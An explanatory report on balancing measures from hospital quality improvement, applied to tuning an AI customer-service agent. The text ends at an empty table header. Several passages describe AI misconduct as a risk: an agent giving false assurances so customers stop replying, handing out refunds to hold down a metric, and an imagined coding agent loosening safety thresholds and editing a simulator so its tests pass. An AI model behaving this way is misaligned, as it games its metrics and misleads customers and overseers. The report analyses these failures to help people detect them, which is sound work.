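# Balancing measures as a check on the side effects of optimized AI deployments

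## What balancing measures are and how quality improvement uses them

A balancing measure is a number that a team tracks alongside its target metric, the number it is trying to improve, to notice harm that the improvement causes elsewhere. The term comes from quality improvement, a discipline in which staff change how they work in small steps and measure the results. Quality improvement began in manufacturing and is now common in hospitals. Suppose a hospital wants its patients to go home sooner, so its target metric is the average length of stay. An easy way to shorten stays is to send patients home before they are well, so the team also tracks the readmission rate, the share of patients who are back in hospital within a month, as a balancing measure.

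Companies that deploy AI systems also adjust them until a chosen number improves, and they can use the hospital's precaution.

### The Model for Improvement

In health care, balancing measures are part of a larger framework called the Model for Improvement. Associates in Process Improvement developed the model, and the Institute for Healthcare Improvement (IHI), a US nonprofit, uses it to guide its own work. The model has two parts. One is a set of three questions, listed on the US Indian Health Service (IHS) page *Model for Improvement*: what the team is trying to accomplish, how it will know that a change is an improvement, and what changes it can make to get there. The other is the Plan-Do-Study-Act cycle, in which the team plans a change, tests it in real work, studies the results, and then adopts, adapts or abandons it. Teams typically start with the aim, according to IHI's *Model for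 Improvement*, but they can take the questions in any order, and they revise their answers as they learn from the tests.

Balancing measures help a team answer the question of how it will know that a change is an improvement. If the team's only evidence is the target metric, anything that moves it in the right direction counts as an improvement, including sending people home too early.

IHI's *How to Improve*, its guide for teams, contrasts measurement for improvement with measurement for research. A researcher runs one large blinded test, controls for as many biases as possible, and collects as much data as possible in case it proves useful. An improvement team runs many small tests in sequence, without blinding, and collects just enough data to decide on the next step. It plots a few measures over time and marks when it made each change. This is cheap and quick, and a ward can do it without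 a statistician, but there is usually no comparison group. When the target metric or the balancing measure moves after a change, the team therefore has to work out whether the change caused it.

### Structure, process, outcome, and what IHI added

The vocabulary for what to measure predates the model. *Evaluating the Quality of Medical Care* (Donabedian, 2005), first published in 1966, described three approaches to judging care.

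An assessor can judge medical care by its outcomes, such as recovery, restored function and survival. Few people dispute that these matter, but many things besides medical care influence them, some take decades to appear, and an assessor cannot tell from a bad outcome where the fault lies. The assessor can instead examine process, which means checking whether doctors followed currently accepted good practice by ordering the right tests, justifying the diagnosis and treating the patient competently. Judgments of process are less final than outcomes, but they bear more directly on whether doctors are practicing medicine properly. A third option is to examine structure, which includes buildings, equipment, staff qualifications and organization. Structure is fairly easy to observe, but its link to good care is often not well established. Donabedian still regarded outcomes as the ultimate test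 of both process and structure.

IHI keeps outcome and process measures, omits structure, and adds balancing measures. In a diabetes program, patients' average hemoglobin A1c (a marker of long-run blood sugar) is an outcome measure, and the share of patients whose A1c the clinic measured twice in the past year is a process measure. Balancing measures check whether changes designed to improve one part of the system are causing new problems in other parts. In one of IHI's examples, a team that tries to take patients off ventilators sooner after surgery should make sure that staff do not have to reinsert more breathing tubes.

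IHI's *Quality Improvement Project Measures Worksheet* gives the typical numbers as one or two outcome measures, three to five process measures, and "sometimes" one or two balancing measures. Balancing measures are thus optional even in the field that teaches them, and Toma, Dreischulte and colleagues (2017) pointed out in *Balancing measures or a balanced accounting of improvement impact* that published projects hardly ever report one.

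Toma and colleagues interviewed improvement experts, mostly in Scotland, and most of those in the individual interviews found the three labels confusing. One objected that readmission rates and average length of stay serve as balancing measures but could equally be outcomes or processes. The objection seems right, because "outcome" and "process" describe what a number measures, while "balancing" describes how a particular project uses it. Readmissions are the balancing measure for a team that is shortening stays. For a team trying to cut readmissions, they are the target metric, and length of stay becomes a sensible balancing measure, since a ward can avoid readmissions by keeping everybody longer. Nobody can therefore draw up a general list of balancing measures, and each team has to work out what pursuing its own target metric could damage.

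### Length of stay and readmissions

In the hospital example, a shorter stay may send people home before they can manage there. The evidence on whether this happens is mixed.

The largest body of data comes from *Trends in length of stay and short-term outcomes among Medicare patients* (Bueno, Ross and colleagues, 2010), which examined nearly seven million US hospital stays for heart failure among older patients. Between 1993 and 2006, the average stay fell from 8.81 days to 6.33. Over the same years, the share of patients readmitted within 30 days rose from 17.2% to 20.1%, and the rise remained after the researchers adjusted for how ill the patients were. Someone who saw only length of stay would have thought the hospitals were simply becoming more efficient.

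The shorter stays were not necessarily bad for patients overall. Deaths within 30 days of admission fell from 12.8% to 10.7%, and some of the extra readmissions may be people who would have died in 1993. Hospitals also sent more patients to skilled nursing facilities (19.9%, up from 13.0%), so part of the care had moved there. The worsening readmission rate was a reason to investigate, but it was not enough by itself to judge whether the change was worthwhile.

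*Hospital length of stay and 30-day readmissions in older people* (Trevisan, Noale and colleagues, 2023) found a similar pattern in Italy. The study followed about 3,100 people aged 65 and over from the mid-1990s to 2018. The average stay fell from 17.3 days to 11.3, while 30-day readmissions rose from 6.6% to 13.6%. The participants were also ageing, which alone would push readmissions up. The association held after adjusting for the group's average age, but it doesn't establish that shorter stays caused the rise in readmissions. In Japan, the government had changed hospital payment to encourage timely discharge. *Reducing Length of Hospital Stay Does Not Increase Readmission Rates* (Kunisawa, Fushimi and Imanaka, 2016) found that shorter stays there did not lead to more readmissions among patients having surgery for early-stage stomach, colon or lung cancer.

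The harm is therefore plausible but not inevitable, and it probably depends on who the patients are and what help they have at home. A hospital has to measure it among its own patients because a study done elsewhere can't show whether it is happening there.

*A trust-wide quality improvement programme to reduce out-of-area placements, length of stay* (McAllister, Aurelio and colleagues, 2025) describes how East London NHS Foundation Trust, which runs mental health services in and around London, used balancing measures in a program that began in April 2024. The trust wanted to stop sending patients to beds far from home and to bring the average stay down to 32 days, and it tracked these as its two outcome measures. It added four process measures, such as bed occupancy and weekly discharges, and three balancing measures: readmissions within 28 days, spending on distant beds, and income from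 selling spare beds to other providers. Staff could see all of them on a shared dashboard, plotted weekly against a baseline of normal operation before the change, from January to April 2024.

Distant placements fell from 66.5 a week to 4.6. The average stay across the trust remained 50.6 days, but fell from 53 days to 43.9 on the adult wards in London. Readmissions stayed at three a week.

Stays got shorter in London and the balancing measure did not move, but a flat balancing measure is reassuring only if it would have risen had the harm occurred. The readmission figure covers the whole trust, including places where stays had not become shorter, so a rise on the London wards could be diluted in it. With only about three readmissions a week, one or two more would be hard to tell from chance. The paper's definition also counts the 28 days from the patient's first admission, not from discharge.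 The wording may just be loose, but if the trust applied it literally, a patient who stayed for five weeks and came back the day after going home would not count. The average stay in the trust is seven weeks, so the measure would then miss many patients.

### From hospitals to an AI agent

Managers and software companies use the same idea under other names. Andrew Grove, who ran the chip maker Intel, told managers to pair their indicators, so that a manager who drives down inventory also watches for shortages (from his 1983 book, as reproduced in Leadership Library's *High Output Management*). Web experiments use guardrail metrics, which have a stated limit on how far they may worsen. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg, 2024) gives the example of a Spotify test that tries to raise the minutes of music people play while checking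 that podcast minutes do not drop too far.

Suppose a company uses an AI agent to answer its customers. An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks over many steps, using tools and acting on other systems. This one can look up an order, change a delivery address or issue a refund. It handles 500 conversations a week, closing some by itself and passing the rest to staff. Staff time is expensive, so the company tunes the agent to close more conversations by itself, either by rewriting its instructions or by training it further on examples of conversations closed without staff.

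The target metric is the share of conversations that the agent closes without a human. The company's balancing measure is the share of customers who return within seven days with the same problem. Before the change, this share was 8%, or about 40 of the 500 conversations in a normal week.

Closing a conversation is like discharging a patient, and a customer who returns on Thursday with Monday's problem is like a readmission. The company knows on Friday how many conversations the agent closed that week, but it must wait another seven days to learn how many of those customers came back, just as a hospital must wait to count readmissions.

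In both cases, the target metric is also a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the organization wants. Most target metrics are proxies. The company wants to solve customers' problems at lower cost, and it uses closed conversations as a target because its software can count them. Length of stay is a proxy too, since a hospital wants patients to recover without spending unnecessary days in bed.

### Side effects and proxy gaming

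Suppose the change works, and the share of conversations closed without a human goes up. This could still be bad in two different ways.

A **side effect** occurs when a real improvement makes something else worse. Suppose the agent now makes several more attempts at a problem before it hands the customer to a person. Many of these attempts succeed, so more customers get what they came for without a human. But customers whose problems the agent cannot solve have to sit through all the attempts first, and they reach a person much later than they used to.

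In **proxy gaming**, the target metric rises but what it stands for doesn't improve. Suppose the software counts a conversation as closed once the customer stops replying. The agent then drifts toward answers that make customers stop replying, such as confidently assuring them that the problem is fixed and they need do nothing more, even though it remains unsolved. When a model learns such a trick because its training rewarded it, researchers call it reward hacking.

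AI researchers have separated these two failures since at least 2016, when *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) illustrated them with an imaginary cleaning robot. The robot might knock over a vase because it can clean faster that way. Or, if it is rewarded for seeing no mess, it might cover the mess with something it cannot see through. Quality improvement has a similar distinction, which Hunter, in *Distorting the System, Distorting the Data or Improving the System*, credits to the management writer Brian Joiner. People under pressure for better figures can improve the system, distort the system, or distort the data. The match is only rough, since the agent in the example falsified nothing and did close those conversations by the company's own definition.

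When a real gain comes with a side effect, the company can keep the change and repair the damage, for instance by letting customers ask for a person at any point, or it can decide that the gain is worth the longer wait. Proxy gaming produces no real gain, so the company should undo the change or count something else.

The two problems may also show up in different balancing measures. False assurances send customers back with the same problem, so the return rate should climb, perhaps from 40 a week to 60. The longer wait for a person might not change the return rate, because those customers do eventually get their problem solved, though more slowly and in a worse mood. To detect that harm, the company would need a second balancing measure, such as the time between a customer's first message and the first reply from a human.

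The hospital example can involve either kind of side effect. If a patient goes home too early and is readmitted within the week, the hospital uses some of the bed-days it seemed to have saved, so part of its gain wasn't real. If his daughter instead takes a month off work to nurse him at home, the hospital's gain is real, but the burden falls on his family. Readmissions would show only the first of these effects.

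## Why improving one metric damages what is not measured

A hospital ward has a fixed number of beds and nurses, and a company has a limited budget for answering its customers. When a team improves one metric, it often takes time and money from something else, usually something nobody is measuring. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) turns this observation into a mathematical model simple enough that one can add a balancing measure and calculate its effect.

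### More values than measures

In the model, a person cares about L attributes of the world, each represented by a number, and the person's true value rises with every attribute. Resources are limited, so once they are all in use, raising one attribute means lowering another. Each attribute has a minimum value.

The person cannot change the world directly, so they rely on an optimizer (the "robot" in the paper). Listing everything they care about is impractical, so they give the optimizer a proxy that depends on only J of the L attributes (J < L). The optimizer then keeps changing the world to raise the proxy, as far as resources allow, without accounting for the other attributes.

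Theorem 1 shows that if this process settles at a final state, every attribute left out of the proxy is at its floor. To see why, suppose the process had settled while some omitted attribute was still above its floor. The optimizer could then lower that attribute slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy. The new state would be feasible and have a higher proxy score, so the process could not have settled. This holds however much the person cares about the omitted attribute.

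The floor might be tolerable. Theorem 2 gives two conditions under which optimization must leave the person worse off by any given amount. The first is that any sufficiently large change to the world is either impossible or undesirable. (Formally, for every level of value, the feasible states that reach it form a compact set.) This tends to hold when each attribute matters less, or is harder to raise, the more of it there already is. The second is that at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough before it hits its floor. When both conditions hold, the result applies to every continuous proxy that rises with each attribute it includes, and to every method of optimization. When large changes can be both possible and desirable, the result doesn't hold for some proxies, and the optimizer can push those as far as they will go while true value keeps returning to an acceptable level.

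### A recommender with four attributes

The paper's example is a system that ranks content for users. Its designers care about ad revenue (A), engagement quality (B), content diversity (C) and community well-being (D). True value is the sum A + B + C + D. The squares of the four numbers can add up to at most 100, a limit that represents users' finite attention and limited screen space. Because of the squares, each further unit of an attribute uses up more of the 100 than the last. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement quality and diversity take some effort, and well-being is extremely hard, so the designers put only A and B into the proxy.

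Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell plotted curves for this example. The starting point and all the figures below were calculated for this report from their formulas, with zero as the minimum for every attribute.

The system starts with A and B at 2 and C and D at 6.78, perhaps because it shows posts in order of date, which keeps the content varied but earns little. True value starts at 17.6. As the optimizer moves resources evenly from C and D to A and B, true value rises until all four attributes reach 5, where it is 20, the most the budget allows. But the proxy, A + B, is only 10 and can still rise to 14.1, so the optimizer continues. By the time C and D have fallen to 2, true value is back at 17.6. As C and D fall from 2 to zero, the proxy gains another 0.6 while true value drops by 3.4, to 14.1.

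A designer who watched only A + B would see steady improvement throughout, and at first the improvement would be real. Good early results from a proxy are therefore weak evidence that more optimization will help.

### Alarms and constraints

Suppose the designers now add a balancing measure for diversity, C, but still cannot measure well-being, D. They could use C as an alarm, stopping all optimization when it falls to 5. They could use it as a constraint, keeping C at 5 or above while optimization continues. Or they could add C to the target metric. The table shows the result of each choice.

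| What the designers do | A and B (each) | C | D | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet (start) | 2 | 6.78 | 6.78 | 17.6 |
| Optimize A + B without a balancing measure | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 |
| Stop everything when C reaches 5; C and D fall together | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20.0 |
| Stop everything when C reaches 5; D falls first | 6.12 | 5 | 0 | 17.2 |
| Hold C at 5 and keep optimizing | 6.12 | 5 | 0 | 17.2 |
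| Optimize A + B + C | 5.77 | 5.77 | 0 | 17.3 |

If C and D fall together, an alarm threshold of 5 stops the process at the best possible point. The designers would be lucky to pick exactly 5, but any threshold between 2 and 6.78 leaves true value higher than it was at the start.

Holding C at 5 works much less well because the optimizer takes the resources from D instead. D falls from 5 to 0 while A and B together gain 2.2, so true value ends up lower than before the project began, though still above 14.1. The constraint protects diversity, which may be all the designers wanted from it, but it does not protect well-being.

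The alarm can protect well-being, which nobody measures, because a fall in C is a sign that the optimizer is drawing on things outside the proxy. This depends on C and D falling together, which the proxy does not ensure, since A + B is the same whether the resources come from C or D. If the optimizer uses up D first, C stays at 6.78 while true value rises to 19.5 and then drops to 17.2. C begins to fall only after D has reached zero, so the alarm goes off in the same state that the constraint produces.

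Once the optimizer has to keep C at 5, C will stay at 5 whatever happens to D. We can then no longer learn anything about well-being from C's level, so it can't serve as a warning.

An alarm can turn into a constraint without anyone deciding that it should. Suppose the company with the customer-service agent sees the share of customers who return with the same problem climb from 8% to 12%. If it stops tuning the agent and reads the conversations, it may find the false assurances, and perhaps other faults it wasn't looking for. If it instead adds a penalty for returning customers and keeps tuning, the agent may learn to give refunds to people who would otherwise have come back. The return rate would fall back to 8%, but the company would spend more on refunds. Repeatedly adjusting the agent until the return rate falls can have the same effect, even without an explicit penalty.

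Other theoretical work supports stopping early. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, derived a stopping rule that provably avoids the stage at which the proxy rises while the true reward falls. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, gave conditions under which a sufficiently capable agent that pursues a fixed proxy ends in catastrophe. They also proved, under a mild condition, that for any limit on how much information a proxy can carry about what people want, some proxy within that limit will improve on the starting point if it is optimized weakly enough. This result, which they call Goldilocks' Law, guarantees that a suitable amount of optimization exists. A team still needs a way to tell when it has reached that amount, and a balancing measure is one candidate.

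### Two remedies and what they assume

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proposed two remedies. One is to make the optimizer leave every attribute the proxy omits exactly as it was. Gains in the proxy are then gains in true value, because nothing else has changed. This constrains every omitted attribute at once, so the optimizer cannot take resources from any of them.

The drawback is that the optimizer can only use resources that were idle or badly divided among the proxy attributes. The example above has no such resources, so with C and D frozen at 6.78, A and B cannot both rise above 2, and nothing improves. If the system had started with C and D at 6, leaving some of the budget unused, A and B could have risen from 2 to 3.74 and true value from 16 to 19.5. A harder problem is that the optimizer has to avoid affecting a large set of attributes that nobody has listed. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell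 expected that doing this robustly would remain difficult.

The other remedy is to update the proxy as the world changes. At regular intervals, the person checks the current state and then keeps the proxy, replaces it or switches the optimizer off. With no further assumptions, the only safe choice is to switch it off immediately, because a worst-case optimizer might destroy a huge amount of some attribute the proxy omits for a tiny gain in the proxy. The analysis therefore assumes an efficient optimizer, which lowers omitted attributes only when doing so is necessary to raise the proxy.

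The person should then put into the proxy whichever attributes currently bring the most value for the resources they use. In the recommender, these are the scarcest attributes. At the start, A and B are at 2, so the designers were right to target them. When all four attributes are at 5, no trade is worth making, and the person should switch the optimizer off. The guarantee holds only near the current state, so the optimizer must not move far between checks, and it must not interfere with the person's ability to change the proxy or stop it. Combining the two remedies leads to the best state but requires the assumptions of both.

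Choosing the right proxy at each step is demanding because the person needs to know the current level of every attribute, including community well-being, which was left out for being so hard to measure. Balancing measures can supply some of that knowledge. Marklund and colleagues also suggested continual updating as a way to avoid their pessimistic result, but left the question of when it would avert catastrophe to future work.

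### Why employers often pay a fixed wage

Economists reached a similar conclusion about people much earlier. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, asked why employers so often pay fixed wages even when they have good measures of output. Their leading example is a proposal to pay teachers based on students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, but critics expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing in favor of the basic skills on the test.

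In Holmström and Milgrom's multitask model, effort on one task makes effort on another harder. The best bonus for test scores shrinks as the unmeasured parts of teaching become more valuable or compete more strongly for the teacher's time, and it can even be negative.

In an extreme case, a homeowner hires a contractor for a renovation and can measure whether the work finishes on time but not how much care goes into it. For a fixed fee, the contractor is willing to work a certain number of hours and doesn't mind how they are divided, so the homeowner can ask for a sensible mix of speed and care. Any bonus for speed makes an hour spent on speed worth more to the contractor than an hour spent on care, so the contractor spends every hour on speed. If work done without care is worthless, the best contract has no bonus. These assumptions are extreme, since real contractors have reputations and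 some pride in their work, but under milder assumptions the same effect appears in a weaker form.

They therefore advise pushing less hard on what is measurable when what isn't measured also matters. They also noted that factories that pay by the piece often monitor quality carefully, which is in effect a balancing measure. Another option is to restrict what employees can do on company time, especially when their performance is hard to measure. The company with the customer-service agent could similarly remove the agent's ability to issue refunds.

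Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, applied this theory to AI agents. In their model, the quality of an agent's work has multiple dimensions, and its evaluation covers only some of them. The agent's effort depends partly on what the evaluation rewards and partly on what its designers want. Only the designers' wishes encourage effort on the unmeasured dimensions, so the agent puts too little effort into them. These dimensions may still improve when effort on a measured one also helps them, as when making an answer more accurate also makes it clearer.

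Wang and Huang also argue that the problem grows with the number of tools an agent has. Each tool adds at least one thing to check, and so does each pair of tools that interact. If every pair interacts, ten tools bring at least 55 things to check and twenty bring at least 210. Unless spending on evaluation grows as fast, the share it covers shrinks toward zero. But this count treats all dimensions as equally important, and a company that chose well could catch most of the harm by checking only a small share of them. Wang and Huang also treat a single overall score as covering only one dimension. That seems wrong, because the distortion depends on which qualities affect the score, and a single score that rose with every quality in the right proportion would cause none.

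### Goodhart's law and its variants

These failures are examples of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down once someone uses them for control. Its best-known form is a later paraphrase that Marilyn Strathern popularized: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Building less-flawed metrics* (Manheim, 2023) credits Keith Hoskin with a blunter version: "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure."

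Optimizing a measure does not always do harm. Karwowski and colleagues trained simulated agents on imperfect proxies in small artificial environments, such as grids and trees, and increased the optimization pressure step by step. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. Their proxies blended the true reward with a random one instead of simply leaving out attributes, so the figure doesn't contradict Theorem 2, and a company can't use it to predict how often to expect trouble. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of the law, in which further optimization is useless, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. Which form applies depends on how the gap between the measure and the goal is distributed. If extremely large gaps are not too rare, hard optimization tends to find them, and harm becomes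 more likely.

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four ways a proxy can fail. A second measure is more useful against some than others.

Regressional Goodhart occurs because a metric contains noise, so the option with the highest score is likely to be one that noise helped. Suppose the customer-service company tries twenty sets of instructions for a week each and keeps the set that closed the most conversations. Part of that set's lead was probably luck. Counting its closed conversations again the following week will reveal this, and so will a second measure whose errors are independent of the first's. A balancing measure may show nothing, because the gain was smaller than it looked but nothing was harmed.

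In extremal Goodhart, the metric tracks the goal over its usual range but not at extreme values. The share of conversations an agent closes might be a good guide to how many problems it solves when that share is 60%, but at 95% the agent is probably closing some conversations that needed a person. The return rate, which is the balancing measure here, should reveal this unless it also becomes unreliable at the extreme. If customers learn that coming back is pointless, they stop doing it, and the return rate improves even though the service is getting worse.

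Causal Goodhart occurs when someone raises the metric in a way that does not advance the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a study of language models trained against a learned score, gives the example of answer length. Informative answers may tend to be both long and good, so the learned score comes to favor length, and training then produces longer answers that are no better. The company would make a similar mistake if it closed each conversation after one minute of silence. Balancing measures work best against this kind of shortcut, as long as the shortcut does not improve them too. Closing a conversation sooner does not solve the person's problem, so the return rate should rise.

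In adversarial Goodhart, another party with its own goals responds to the metric. In the standard story, which may not be true, British officials in India paid a reward for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it. A second measure helps only if that party cannot manipulate it too. Marklund and colleagues imagine a coding agent that maintains the software of an energy grid and is scored on the number of outages and on regular simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them. It then modifies the simulator so that the tests, which were meant to reveal such damage, still pass. A measure can also fail when the agent cannot edit it, since training a model against a monitor may teach the model to evade the monitor.

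Manheim's suggested defenses against gaming include combining several imperfect measures, choosing among them at random, keeping them secret, and choosing them only after the work is done. Secrecy is awkward with employees, who can fairly expect to know how their employer judges them. It is easier with a model in training, which responds only to the scores its developers feed back. But if the company keeps discarding versions of the agent with high return rates, it is selecting for a low return rate and making the balancing measure part of the target, even though the training never used that number.

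## Choosing balancing measures for an AI deployment

Research on hospitals gives a team that shortens stays good reason to watch readmissions. A company that deploys an AI agent has much less research to go on, so it has to work out for itself what its target metric could damage. It can do so in six steps:

1. State the target metric, including exactly how the software counts it.
2. Ask who bears the cost if the team reaches the target the wrong way.
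3. List the harms those people could suffer.
4. Pick a few of the harms to measure.
5. Record a baseline before making the change.
6. Name who may act on the measures, and what they may do.

As part of the first step, the team behind the customer-service agent writes down that a conversation counts as closed once the customer stops replying. The team can then find candidate harms by imagining the laziest ways to close more conversations without a human and asking who each would hurt. False assurances, or making it hard to reach a person, would hurt customers. Handing out refunds to end conversations would cost the company money. If the agent promises things it cannot deliver, support staff have to deal with the angry customers. None of this directly affects the people who tune the agent, so they may not notice it unless they look.

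### Harms a team expects and harms it doesn't

Toma and colleagues held 15 interviews and two focus groups with 24 participants. They sorted a project's consequences by whether people want them and whether the team expected them. Goals are expected benefits. Trade-offs are expected harms, which a team accepts because it believes the benefits are larger. Unpleasant and pleasant surprises are unexpected harms and benefits, which emerge only after the change is in place. The focus groups thought a consequence could be more or less expected, and a harm that a nurse partly foresaw may well surprise her manager.

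Balancing measures mostly cover trade-offs, since a team can't choose a measure in advance for a harm it hasn't imagined. One focus group participant described a maternity service that induced births at 40 weeks to prevent stillbirths. The inductions led to extra monitoring, higher costs and less satisfied patients. They also filled the beds, so women with a serious medical need for an induction could not schedule one. A team that tracked complications only among the women it induced early would have missed the scheduling problem, because it affected other women.

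Some unexpected side effects are serious enough to end a project. Toma and colleagues cite a program that changed the antibiotics given before surgery to reduce infections with the gut bacterium *Clostridium difficile*. More orthopedic patients then developed acute kidney injury, and a change in national policy ended the new regimen for orthopedic surgery. In another case, an electronic alert almost completely blocked doctors from ordering the blood thinner warfarin together with a particular antibiotic. The alert delayed treatment that patients needed, and the investigators judged the delays serious enough to switch it off.

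Teams can also be wrong about the harms they do expect. When one group cut back on blood tests for newborns at risk of sepsis, people feared that sick babies would get antibiotics later, but on average treatment started earlier.

### How seldom teams measure harm

Toma and colleagues drew on four reviews of published projects. Of 94 studies that used Plan-Do-Study-Act cycles, six reported an observation that counted against the change. One of 100 studies of care around surgery reported an unfavorable or unintended event. None of 34 studies of improvement methods in surgery reported unintended consequences, and only one of 121 studies of efforts to reduce falls and catheter infections measured any. In a fifth review, of antibiotic prescribing in hospitals, the share was slightly higher, with 11 of 110 studies reporting data on unintended harm.

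The reviewers asked somewhat different questions, so the figures don't combine into a single rate. Some teams may also have measured harms without reporting them. But the experts' accounts also suggest that balancing measures are uncommon. One policymaker described a safety program with 49 pages of measures, of which probably two or three were balancing measures.

The effort of collecting data is part of the explanation. In the Scottish programs that most of the experts knew, clinical staff collected nearly all the data themselves, and one expert pointed out that this takes time away from patients. A company with an AI agent has less of this work because its software already records every message, transfer and refund. But it still takes a lot of work to find harms that the logs don't show, such as a customer giving up and buying elsewhere.

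### Which harms deserve a measure

In *A balanced approach to identifying, prioritising and evaluating all potential consequences*, Toma, Dreischulte and colleagues (2019) asked a larger panel what to measure. They used a Delphi study, in which experts rate a list of statements, see how the whole panel rated them, and then rate them again. Sixty panellists completed both rounds. The researchers counted a statement as agreed if at least 80% of the panel rated it very or extremely important.

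All 60 panelists rated measuring goals that highly, while 95% did so for trade-offs and 90% for unpleasant surprises. Pleasant surprises fell short at 70%. Nearly half the panel had less than two years' experience with balancing measures, and a third had none. Much of this is therefore opinion about what teams should do, from people with little experience of doing it.

The panel wanted a measure whenever serious (100%) or moderate (95%) harm to patients was possible. It also wanted one for a heavy extra workload, whether on the service making the change (98%) or on other services (95%). No low-severity harm reached the threshold, although one panellist warned that outsiders misjudge severity, because an extra minute on a task may look trivial to them but disrupt a clinician's whole schedule.

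Moderate costs to services outside health care just missed the threshold, at 78%, while moderate costs within health care reached 85%. A company might do well to give more weight to costs that fall outside it. Its own staff will complain if the agent makes their work harder, but people outside the company have fewer ways to complain, so the company learns more by measuring the effects on them.

The panel also voted on who should take part. It wanted the staff who deliver the care involved at every stage, from identifying harms to interpreting the data. It agreed that patients should help identify harms (83%), but didn't reach agreement on whether they should help decide which to measure (70%). Only two panellists identified as patients or carers and one as a service user representative, so a different panel might have voted differently. For interpreting the data, 91% favored bringing in improvement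 advisors, who are outside the local team and can be more detached. Similarly, the company could ask support staff and customers what could go wrong, and have somebody outside the tuning team read the results.

### A trade-off in diabetes care

Treating diabetes too intensively can push a patient's blood sugar dangerously low. The Veterans Health Administration, which provides health care to US veterans, had initiatives to reduce this overtreatment. An easily foreseen risk was that doctors would leave more patients with blood sugar that was too high, and a study of veterans followed up on this trade-off.

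*Balancing measures* (2019) compared 171,875 patients at high risk of low blood sugar in 2013 with 166,703 in 2016. It defined overtreatment as a hemoglobin A1c below 7% and undertreatment as one above 9%. The average overtreatment rate across facilities fell from 40.3% to 37.75%, while undertreatment rose from 10.3% to 11.0%. A team that tracked only overtreatment would have missed the rise in undertreatment. Whether the overall change was beneficial depends on how much harm each kind of error does.

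Undertreatment rose by an average of 0.7 percentage points, but the change at individual facilities ranged from a fall of 4.6 points to a rise of 7.2. Aron, Tseng and colleagues (2018) presented an earlier version of the study in *Proceedings from the 10th Annual Conference on the Science of Dissemination*, using a stricter definition of overtreatment (an A1c below 6%). In that version, overtreatment fell in 57.2% of facilities and undertreatment in 42.0%, but both fell in only 15.9%, compared with the roughly 24% expected if the two changes were unrelated.

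The study had no comparison group, so it can't show that the initiatives caused the rise. If they did, a plausible explanation is that doctors relaxed treatment for everybody instead of only for those whose blood sugar was too low, which would raise the whole range of A1c values. The original overtreatment may also have been partly a side effect of earlier performance measures. US measures for diabetes had concentrated on undertreatment, and *Identification of outliers and positive deviants for healthcare improvement* notes that this focus can lead doctors to overtreat some patients.

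### Harms that the first team had not covered

In 2007, a team at a children's hospital in Cincinnati tried to speed up pain relief for children with broken arms or legs. Its target metric was the share of children given intravenous opioids who got their first dose within 45 minutes of arrival. In *Long-Term Sustainability of Timely Emergency Department Analgesia for Fractures*, Sterrett, Kurowski and Byczkowski (2017) reviewed the records up to mid-2014. They found that the gain had lasted, and they looked for two harms that the original team's balancing measures had not covered.

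One worry was that the new process made intravenous lines so convenient that staff would place them in children who could have taken a painkiller by mouth or as a nasal spray. Sterrett and colleagues counted a line as potentially avoidable if it was used only to give the child a single dose of opioid. The share of lines that were potentially avoidable did not rise after 2007.

This is mildly reassuring, but the measure has a flaw. The share began to drop sharply in September 2010, at about the time the hospital allowed nurses to give a second dose when a child needed one. A child who got a second dose no longer counted, even if a nasal spray would have worked as well. The measure therefore improved without any sign that staff were placing fewer unnecessary lines.

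The other worry was that staff would start using the process for other patients, which would pull doctors and nurses away from their work more often. Of 944 children who went through it between November 2012 and June 2014, 22% did not have the kind of fracture it was meant for. But 91% of those children had another painful injury, so Sterrett and colleagues thought this wider use might be a benefit.

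They could not tell how far the process had spread since 2007, because the hospital's records did not identify these patients until November 2012. They also did not measure whether other patients waited longer while staff were busy with the fracture cases, which was the original reason for worrying about spread. A baseline from 2007 and a record of other patients' waiting times would have helped answer both questions.

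### What makes a measure useful for an AI system

A company can change an AI agent much faster than a hospital can change a ward, and the agent itself may write many of the records. Both facts affect which measures are worth having.

The team should be able to write down how pursuing the target could cause the harm that the balancing measure tracks. For example, they might write, "If the agent closes conversations by giving false assurances, more customers will come back with the same problem." A general health figure, such as how often the website is down, wouldn't reveal this harm because false assurances don't affect it.

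It matters how quickly a balancing measure responds, because the agent may change every week. If the cancellation rate takes three months to respond, it reflects a dozen versions of the agent, and nobody can tell which one drove customers away. A return within seven days can be traced to a version. When a serious harm only shows up slowly, the company can change the agent less often or look for an early sign of the same harm.

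The data should also come from a source that the agent does not write, which can be hard to arrange. For example, counting customers who return with the same problem requires deciding whether two problems are the same. If the agent assigns a topic to each conversation, a new version that labels topics more finely will lower the measured return rate even if just as many customers come back. The company could instead match the customer and the order number. This would also count some people who return about the same order for a new reason, but the baseline would include them too. Even with an independent record, the agent can still reduce repeat contacts by giving refunds.

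Finally, the measure needs enough events to reveal a change. The agent's usual 40 returns a week typically vary by about six either way by chance, so an increase of half, to 60, is clear within a week. Payment disputes, in which a customer asks the bank to reverse a charge, might occur twice a week. If they also increased by half, the company would need about 20 weeks of data to see it as clearly, because 40 disputes would normally take that long to accumulate.

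The same arithmetic limits how finely a team can divide its data. The diabetes study supports looking at groups separately, since an average can conceal a large harm to one group. But if a tenth of the customers write in Spanish, they account for only about four returns a week, and a 50% increase in their returns would take around ten weeks to show up as clearly.

### Five candidates for the customer-service agent

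The table applies these tests to harms that the agent could cause. The company would record all five figures outside the agent.

| Balancing measure | Harm it could show | Source and delay | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
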